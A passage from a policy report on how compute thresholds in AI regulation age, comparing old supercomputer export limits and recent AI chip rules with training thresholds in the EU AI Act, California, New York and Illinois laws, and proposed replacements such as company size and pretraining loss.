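0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion.

The bureau expected licence applications for fast computers to fall by about 90 per cent, though this meant only six fewer applications in six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75 as the new limit. Under that limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002 no longer needed them.

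While rewriting the rules, the bureau found an exemption for computers of 500 MTOPS or less that officials had "repeatedly overlooked". The exemption had applied to nothing since 1998, when the main limit rose above 500 MTOPS. The threshold for exports to countries accused of supporting terrorism was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985. The bureau converted that threshold into the new unit at roughly the same level.

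In 2002, the Commerce Department told GAO that replacing MTOPS would require changing the statute. But the president later reported the new metric to Congress under the existing act, which still referred to MTOPS. The president still had to report later increases in the threshold to Congress. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records one that the Wassenaar countries agreed to in December 2009 and the president reported in February 2011.

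### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

The 2006 score suited nuclear simulations but was a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for AI. Developers train language models mostly with 16-bit or shorter operations, which the score did not count. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second but at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit ones.

In October 2022 the bureau introduced a limit designed for AI chips. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the word length in bits, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. For the A100, the speed calculation gives

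312 × 16 = 4,992,

and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials included the link speed because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. It also resembled an idea from the MTOPS years, when some experts proposed controlling the network equipment that turned ordinary computers into clusters.

Within about a month, Nvidia offered the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the H800, a version of its newer H100 that also had slower links. Both were legal to sell in China, and both performed 16-bit operations as fast as the originals. Engineers could compensate for the slower links by arranging the computation differently, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

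The bureau dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. It kept the speed calculation, now called total processing performance, and required a licence for any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip scoring 1,600 or more needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Without this test, a company could have sold a powerful chip as several small ones for the buyer to connect. Chips just below these thresholds faced somewhat looser limits.

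Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was below one of the looser limits, which began at 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below another, which began at 3.2. It was about a seventh as fast as the H100 at 16-bit operations, so this time the buyer lost much of the training speed. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it useful for running finished models, and neither of the bureau's measures counted memory. In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia to start requiring licences for the H20, and that summer it said it would grant them.

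The 2023 limit also covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China.

### From the chip to the customer

The 2026 rules depend more on who uses a chip and where. In January the bureau agreed to consider licences for chips as fast as Nvidia's H200, which scores more than three times the 4,800 limit. In May it confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever the company is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had existed.

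Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule to stop this took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. It also extends the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes many American-owned buyers. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

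None of these changes depended on chips getting faster or slower. A rule about customers is harder for chip designers to get round, but exporters can no longer tell from a specification sheet whether they need a licence.

| Limit | How long it lasted | Who could change it | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTOPS licence limit, 1992 to 2006 | Five months to four years | The president | Caught ordinary computers; missed clusters |
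| MTOPS notice level, from 1997 | A few weeks to four years | The president, after a report and a wait of 180 days, later 60 | Caught desktop computers |
| Chip speed and link speed, October 2022 | One year | The Commerce Department | Missed the A800 and H800 |
| Total processing performance and density, October 2023 | Category still in use in November 2026 | The Commerce Department | Missed the H20; caught a gaming card |

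The errors differed because products approached the limits from opposite sides. Computer makers were building faster machines for everyone, and these passed the fixed limit whether or not a foreign army wanted them, so over-inclusion was the more visible result. Nvidia's chips started above the chip limit, and the company reduced their performance to meet it, which produced under-inclusion. The chip limits were much easier to correct. Export rules are exempt from the usual public consultation, so the bureau could file the November 2026 rule three days before it took effect, whereas the 1999 notice level took 180 days. But Nvidia had time within a year to design and sell two products that complied with the 2022 limit.

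### The case for a limit that keeps moving

A limit that needs frequent revision can still work. Suppose the fastest computers double in speed every year and the US government always sets its limit at the top speed of two years earlier. Officials must raise the limit every year, but a rival country held to it has only a quarter of the best available speed, so a simulation that takes one week in America takes the rival four.

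The White House made a version of this argument in 2006, when it said that controlling only the most advanced systems would preserve America's lead. Some evidence suggests that the delay mattered. A 2001 government study cited by GAO found that faster computers shorten the time needed to design a nuclear weapon and bring it to full-scale testing, and that speeds of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's designers. Clusters were an imperfect substitute, since without a manufacturer's software the operators had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single fast machine, although the State Department thought they had made control impossible.

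Nobody measured how much the MTOPS limits delayed any weapons programme, so the case for them is plausible but unproven. The chip limits are easier to compare directly. The H800 kept the H100's 16-bit speed, so the 2022 limit probably caused only a short delay. A developer with H20s would need almost seven times as many chips to match the H100's speed. That is a substantial obstacle to training a large model, even before counting the cost of connecting the chips.

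### How far the comparison applies to training thresholds

A training threshold, like an MTOPS limit, uses an amount of computation as a proxy for danger, and technical progress changes what that amount can do. Just as buyers could cluster permitted computers to reach a forbidden speed, developers can use distillation or extra inference compute to get more capability than a model's own training total suggests. A replacement metric can also go out of date. In the 2006 reform, officials removed short operations from the metric because counting them exaggerated the value of ordinary computers, but sixteen years later they had to write a new formula because AI depended on those operations.

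Officials controlling hardware have a large advantage over those regulating training because a computer or chip is a physical object with a published speed, which an inspector can find and count. A developer can improve an algorithm without buying anything or telling anyone. The government can estimate the amount of computation used in training from chips and electricity, but it can't tell from inspecting a data centre that a new method has made each operation three times as useful.

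Inspection has often been weaker in practice. China refused all checks on exported computers until 1998, and by January 2002 American officials had about 700 checks outstanding. A visit could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner did with it. Remote access makes this worse, because a company in China can use chips that an inspector would find in their proper place in Malaysia.

Export officials also knew that an outdated MTOPS limit had to be raised, because computers only got faster. A training threshold, by contrast, can become too high and too low at the same time. The consequences of a wrong number also differ, since an export limit can stop a sale altogether, whereas most laws with training thresholds require reports and tests.

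Finally, companies had a strong incentive to point out that the MTOPS limits were out of date. Apple did so on television, and a letter from a computer industry group prompted the 2002 increase. By contrast, a developer whose powerful model falls below a training threshold benefits from saying nothing. Anthropic did disclose that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 operations, but that threshold was more than three years old by then.

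## Why thresholds in statutes are slow to change

American presidents raised the limit on the speed of exported computers seven times between 1994 and 2002, because they had the authority to change it. Legislators, however, have put most AI thresholds into statutes, which only another statute can change unless the original gives someone else that power. A revision clause specifies who may change a law's thresholds or definitions, and how.

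### The revision clauses

The European Union has the strongest such clause in force. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission must amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would do this by a delegated act, which can change non-essential parts of an EU law without a new law. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The change then takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either body objects.

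Article 51(3) sets no deadline for updating the threshold, and the Commission did not change it in the clause's first two years. The clause also lets the Commission supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators, so it could add a capability test alongside the count of operations. Dropping the count would probably require a new law.

In the United States, Biden's executive order required the Commerce Secretary to update its technical conditions regularly, but President Trump revoked it before the department finished the first version. The state laws passed since then give officials less power. New York's amended RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations to implement the law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), these may include further reporting requirements. However, the 10^26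 figure is part of the statute's definition, and the power to implement a statute does not normally include the power to rewrite it. Starting in January 2028, the office must also recommend any updates to the governor and legislature.

Illinois is slower still. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed text of SB 315 (an intermediate version of the bill), requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029 with "recommended updates to this Act, if any", but gives the agency no power to change the threshold. A separate bill of the same name, the General Assembly's *SB3312*, would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions specifically.

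| Law | Who may change the compute threshold | Procedure | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, European Union | European Commission | Delegated act, which the Parliament or Council can block | When necessary, with no deadline |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Agency rule | Regularly, as needed |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Regulation approved by a nine-member board | By January 2027, then every year |
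| SB 53, California, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Regulation, taking account of outside views | By January 2027, then every year, but optional |
| SB 53, California, as enacted | Legislature | New statute, with advice from the Department of Technology | Advice by January 2027, then every year; no deadline for acting on it |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended | Probably only the legislature | New statute, with advice from the new office | Advice from January 2028; no deadline for acting on it |
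| SB 315, Illinois, engrossed text | Legislature | New statute, with advice from the emergency management agency | Advice by January 2029, then every year; no deadline for acting on it |

### How California gave up the power to update

Under the text in AGORA, SB 1047 would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations each year updating the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning. The agency would have had to consider how much computation had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds used in federal law, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, would have had to approve the regulations. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force.

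The agency could change the number of operations, but not the separate condition that the computation cost more than $100 million. It could therefore have exempted more models by raising the threshold, but lowering it would have had little or no effect. For example, a model trained with 10^25 operations costs only about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so the bill would still have exempted it if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25.

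Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" each year from 2027, according to an analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The new definition could use model capabilities or a company's resources in place of training compute, but it could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. It also had to be as simple as possible, let companies work out before training whether it covered them, and let outsiders check. If the Attorney General found that a smaller company might create substantial catastrophic risk, the draft provided only for a report to the legislature with a proposal, so California still could not have acted quickly against a small company with a dangerous model.

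On 20 August the bill still gave the Attorney General the power to redefine whom it covered. By 5 September legislators had replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the change in its September analysis among several that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The July analysis reproduces one of those concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups wrote that the Attorney General should not have "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered. They doubted that the office had the expertise and suggested that a legislative committee could review the definition every year instead.

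The same letter warned that a threshold based only on operations could soon become obsolete and require the legislature to amend the law again. The trade groups therefore objected both to the threshold and to the Attorney General's power to replace it. These objections were not quite contradictory, because the groups wanted a definition based on risk and thought the draft tied the Attorney General too closely to company size. They did not get that definition, and they still opposed the bill unless it was amended further.

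The record does not show who asked for this change. In CalMatters' transcript of the September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Senator Wiener simply announces that the Attorney General will lose the authority to issue regulations. Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Cost may have been one reason. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported in August that the Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for all its duties under the bill, and could not absorb the cost. That could explain why legislators took work away from the Attorney General, but not why they didn't give the power to another agency.

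Another of the September amendments made the threshold matter more by applying it to each model instead of each developer. Under the July draft, a developer that had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations would have had to report critical incidents involving any of its foundation models, including smaller ones. Under the enacted law, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside the reporting duty. The July draft would have covered them if Anthropic had trained at least one model above the threshold.

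Legislators knew the threshold might go out of date. According to the September analysis, more efficient training may reduce the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm, and compute may not remain the best proxy. The Department of Technology may therefore recommend a definition based on capabilities. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, lists due dates for this advice every January from 2027 to 2039.

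Suppose the department recommends a new threshold on time and legislators agree at once. A California bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to make it urgent. By then the figure of 10^26 would be about 4.2 years old. If algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold each year, the computation needed for a fixed capability would have fallen by a factor of

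3^4.2 ≈ 100,

from 10^26 operations to about 10^24. A regulation would have taken time too, since California requires at least 45 days for public comment and allows an agency up to a year from its first notice. The Attorney General could have started earlier, however, and would not have needed a majority in two chambers or the governor's signature.

### Collingridge's dilemma and ossification

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and industries have come to depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, since nobody can reliably make the right one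 at the start.

The Collingridge dilemma fits compute thresholds only in part. Officials chose 10^26 in 2023 with little evidence about what a model trained with that much compute could do, and better evidence arrived after the number had spread. But Collingridge was concerned with technologies that become physically and economically entrenched. Changing a number in a statute would require some companies to write safety reports, which would cost little compared with replacing a power grid. The main obstacles to changing the number are legal and political.

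A second theory concerns the agencies to which legislatures delegate. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the American legal scholar Thomas McGarity argued that federal rule-making had ossified, becoming so burdensome that agencies avoided it. Courts had come to expect a detailed answer to every serious objection, the White House reviewed costs and benefits, and Congress kept requiring more analyses. Agencies issued informal guidance instead, and they left old rules alone because revising a rule took as much work as writing one.

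Workplace chemical limits are an example of how slowly thresholds can change. In 1971 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted several hundred exposure limits, many of them based on recommendations from 1968. In 1989 it tried to update them together, tightening 212 and adding 164. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each chemical that the risk was significant and the new limit was feasible. Most of the old limits still apply.

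Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether such cases are typical. For a 2010 article, they used the federal government's regular listings of planned regulations to track thousands of rules between 1983 and 2006, and compared those that faced extra procedures, such as White House review, with those that did not. The procedures generally did little to delay rules, and some were associated with faster completion. For a 2012 article, they counted the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990 and timed them from proposal to completion. If McGarity were right, the department should have issued fewer rules, and more slowly, as procedures accumulated, but they found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of this.

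Richard Pierce, another legal scholar, replied that most Interior rules are minor and that ossification affects the few with large economic stakes. Counting only from a rule's proposal also leaves out the years an agency may spend preparing it, and the rules it never proposes. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue its major standards, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The findings are compatible, because an agency can issue routine rules quickly while its most contested ones stall.

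A yearly change to a compute threshold may or may not count as a routine rule. It would replace one number with another and affect few companies, but those companies can afford to sue. Speed also depends on the procedure. The Commerce Department can change chip limits within days, without public consultation, whereas its proposed reporting rule for AI developers was unfinished after four months. The research on ossification, the slowing of agency rulemaking, is therefore a reason to design an agency's power carefully, but a weak argument for leaving the number to a legislature, which may be slower.

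### The politics of moving a line

Companies just below an existing threshold have a reason to oppose lowering it. They know what a lower one would cost them, while the people it might protect can't tell that they would benefit. Companies above the threshold may want it lowered. Anthropic, which has asked for a lower threshold since June, told California legislators in 2025 that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed. A lower threshold would cost such a company little and extend the same duties to its rivals.

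American bank regulation shows how these interests can change a threshold. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Medium-sized banks lobbied for a higher threshold, and in 2015 the head of Silicon Valley Bank sent a Senate committee a statement supporting one. In 2018, Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply some rules to banks with at least $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the start of 2023 and failed that March. The Federal Reserve's review put much of the blame on the bank's managers, but also found that the lighter regulation had made supervision less effective.

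Supporters of a law may prefer an outdated number to a new negotiation, which could weaken other provisions. In New York, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it, writing that it imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the earlier article in full. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

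The rewriting did give New York an office with the power to make rules, and legislators sometimes strengthen a law when they return to it, as New York's did with AI companions. But a legislator who wants to correct only the compute threshold can't be sure that others will leave the penalties alone.

Thresholds are also harder to change when states copy them from one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's, and all three states use a threshold of 10^26. A shared threshold is convenient for developers, who need only one calculation. If California lowered its threshold, Illinois and New York would have to pass their own amendments or accept different coverage, and companies could object to any change that left the laws mismatched.

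Legislators also have reasons of principle not to delegate, since deciding whom a law covers is close to deciding what the law is. The trade groups' complaint about unchecked authority had some merit against the July draft, which let one elected official change the definition without anyone's approval. The complaint is weaker against the European clause, which lets either the Parliament or the Council block a change, and against SB 1047, which included a board.

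### The case for a fixed number

The simplest argument for leaving the threshold alone is that it gives developers certainty. A developer planning a training run costing tens of millions of dollars wants to know its duties before it buys the computation. If an agency can change the threshold every January, a run that starts below the threshold in October may finish above the new one. A transition period would solve this, for instance by applying each new threshold only to runs that start at least six months after the agency sets it.

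Setting a threshold in a statute makes legislators accountable for it, because they vote in public and voters can remove them. That is a strong reason for legislators to choose the first threshold, which settles what kind of company the state will supervise. It is a weaker reason for them to vote on later corrections that preserve the original purpose. If legislators meant to cover models of a certain capability, and better algorithms have since moved half of those models below the threshold, then keeping the same number exempts those models without a vote.

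Fixing a number in statute can also make it harder for companies to lobby for changes. A company has to persuade a majority of legislators to change a statute, but perhaps only a few officials to change a regulation, and it can try again at every revision. The history of export controls gives this worry some support, since a letter from the computer industry prompted the 2002 increase. But lobbying also shapes statutes, and a fixed number then preserves the result, whichever side won. With SB 53, the opposition's success made later correction harder.

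### Remedies and their records

Automatic adjustment avoids both lobbying and delay, if a suitable index exists. American companies planning a large merger have had to notify the antitrust authorities since the 1970s. Congress set the main size threshold at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for 24 years, while inflation pushed deals of ever smaller real value above it. In 2000, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million and tied it to gross national product. The Federal Trade Commission has recalculated the threshold every year since 2005, and by 2025 it was $126.4 million.

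Indexing the merger-notification threshold to gross national product kept its dollar amount up to date but did not change what it measured. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission found that five large technology companies had made hundreds of acquisitions in the previous decade that they did not have to report. Training compute also has no comparable index that a statistical office publishes and no single company controls. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, and the companies a threshold would cover hold the best data. SB 1047 used an index only where a reliable one existed, tying its dollar amounts to consumer prices.

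Expiry dates are meant to force a legislature to reconsider a law. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the main statute behind American controls on computers, had one. Congress let the act lapse in 1994, revived it in 2000 and let it lapse again in August 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers, renewing the emergency every year, until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. For most of those 24 years, the act's expiry did not lead Congress to revise the law, and the controls continued. California has no similar emergency power for SB 53, so if a definition in it expired, the reporting duties could end altogether.

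Scheduled review has a better record when someone can enforce it. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality standards every five years. The agency set its limit for lead at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years. Campaigners in Missouri won a court order that set a deadline for a new review, and in 2008 the agency cut the limit to 0.15. The schedule alone did not get the limit changed, but it placed a legal duty on the agency that the campaigners could enforce, and the agency had the power to act on what it found.

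The European Commission can change the EU threshold but has no deadline for deciding whether to do so, while California's Department of Technology has a deadline but can only advise. A court could perhaps order the department to produce a late report, but no court would order legislators to adopt it. The simplest improvement in Europe would be a deadline for the Commission to either amend the number or publish its reasons for keeping it. California would have to restore a power to make regulations, ideally with a body that could reject them.

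The remaining remedy is to legislate a principle and let regulators fill in the details. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulations and codes of practice explain what that means in each industry. Officials can revise a code without amending the act. In 1974, 651 employees died at work, compared with 124 workers in 2024–25, though part of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry rather than from the act.

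In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that a precise rule takes more work to write and a general standard takes more work to apply, so rules are worthwhile when many people do similar things often. Few companies train frontier models, and each run is different, which favours a standard. But under a standard, the regulator must be able to judge whether each company's precautions are reasonable, and the European unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models began that work with 36 people.

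## Proposed replacements: a lower line, company size, training loss and capability tests

A legislature replacing its compute threshold could lower the number or regulate large companies instead of large models. It could also base the rule on the results of training, measured by a model's error in predicting text or its scores on capability tests.

### A lower compute threshold

Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for rules that begin at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models above that lower threshold and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, these developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, submit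 to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. The government could block a model that posed a grave enough risk.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). The draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model (陈, *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, 2026). The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in losses, from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. 陈 notes that no publicly known AI incident has reached that level. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous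 model harder to stop (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected instead that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the 10^25 threshold is about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models, and that the costs would fall most heavily on small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

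The size condition in Anthropic's framework addresses much of this. A company with $20 million in revenue and a research budget of $200 million could train a model with 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the framework. The bill probably contains the same condition, because an Anthropic spokesperson said that the draft reflected the framework's recommendations, but the full draft was not public when 陈 described it.

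Even with a size condition, the bill would cover some startups. Cursor, which makes programming software, was founded in 2022 and announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. Its Composer 2.5 model may have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train, including those used for the Chinese model it was built on, so the bill would probably cover Cursor. Sacks also has some reason to say "eventually". A run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, and the price is falling, so before long almost any software company with $500 million in AI revenue could afford one. The compute condition would then exclude few companies of that size, and coverage would depend almost entirely on the size condition.

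The figure of 10^27 is harder to defend. Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic revealed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than ten times 10^25, not a hundred times. Another developer may well have trained a model with 10^27 operations, but Sacks's comparison does not hold for the leading models as a group.

Lowering the threshold would also help only for a limited time, because efficiency gains of three to six times a year would cancel a tenfold reduction in about two years or less. The proposed rules would exempt a covered company's models below 10^25, which could include a reasoning model as good for its time as DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic concedes in the framework that dangerous models may eventually need less computation, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

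### Regulating the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a larger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025. They argued that the law should regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. The law might cover a company that spent at least a certain amount, such as $1 billion, on AI research and development in a year.

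Bank supervision works in a similar way. Supervisors examine a bank's management, reserves and controls as a whole, because a bank can fail for reasons they would not find by looking at any single loan. Likewise, an AI company can let someone steal a model's weights, or use an unfinished model carelessly in its own research, for reasons that may have little to do with how much computation was used to train the model.

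Regulating the company would also cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which SB 53's duty to report incidents leaves out. Research spending is a particularly good measure here because it includes the experiments and data generation that now take up so much of leading companies' computation.

The existing state laws measure revenue, which can lag behind a company's technical ability. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in its first year without selling a product. A revenue test would not have covered it, however advanced its research was. Anthropic's alternative condition, $1 billion a year in research spending, would cover such a company once its spending reached that level.

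Auditors can check both figures, though companies have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI research. A company may use the same chips to train a model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, and an accountant must divide their cost between the two. A company could also move its research into a separate firm, which is why SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates. A threshold based on spending alone would also cover the wrong companies, such as a bank that spent $1 billion a year on software to detect fraud, so the law also needs a condition about what the company builds. Anthropic uses 10^25 operations as that condition.

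A fixed sum of money ages in much the same way as a fixed amount of computation. Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years. A dollar spent on training then goes

3 × 2^(1/2) ≈ 4.2

times as far each year, and the training cost of a given capability falls to a hundredth in about 3.2 years. Staff and failed experiments will not become cheaper at that rate, but the direction is clear. Company size is a reasonable guide to who will reach a new capability first. It is a poor guide to who can reproduce an old one, and it might well have missed DeepSeek, whose final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million.

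### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text, so unlike a count of operations it reflects improvements in algorithms. For each token in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of

−ln(p)

over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Researchers often convert this figure into perplexity by raising e to the power of the loss. For this model the perplexity is 2, which means that it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

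Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. These would be industry commitments, though a legislature could use the same measure as a trigger.

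机器之心 lists the advantages Pachocki sees in using loss for this purpose: it sums up broad ability in one number, it does not saturate as ordinary benchmarks do, it may warn of abilities that nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in some time. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes both and welcomes the measure, but finds that it misses at least half the picture.

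Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. That could happen soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a loss of 0.761. At the faster rate, a released model would reach 0.70 in

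(0.761 − 0.70) ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.39 years,

or under five months. At the older rate it would take almost three years. OpenAI's best internal model was already at 0.732 in November and could get there sooner. A regulator who chose a limit in 2025 would have misjudged badly when developers would reach it.

### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons against using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table combines the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, as 机器之心 reports them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the same figures with some of the scores rounded.

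| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The three Claude models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by more than ten points. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with hardly any difference in loss. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.89, they would have held back GPT-4.5 and released o3, the more capable model.

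The opposite mismatch has since appeared. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while the capability index shows no acceleration of that size. A given fall in loss therefore corresponds to different gains in capability at different times, which is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone. However, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki did not propose such a limit and had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness.

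Kaplan's next objection is that technical choices can change the loss without changing what the finished model can do. In the simplest case, nobody is trying to manipulate the figure. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 900. If its software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, the average loss is 0.90 per token, and if it divides it into 1,500, the average is 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss. Each company also measures loss on its own code. As oaoage explains, outsiders can therefore compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not their levels. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, which, taken literally, is far below the level at which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities.

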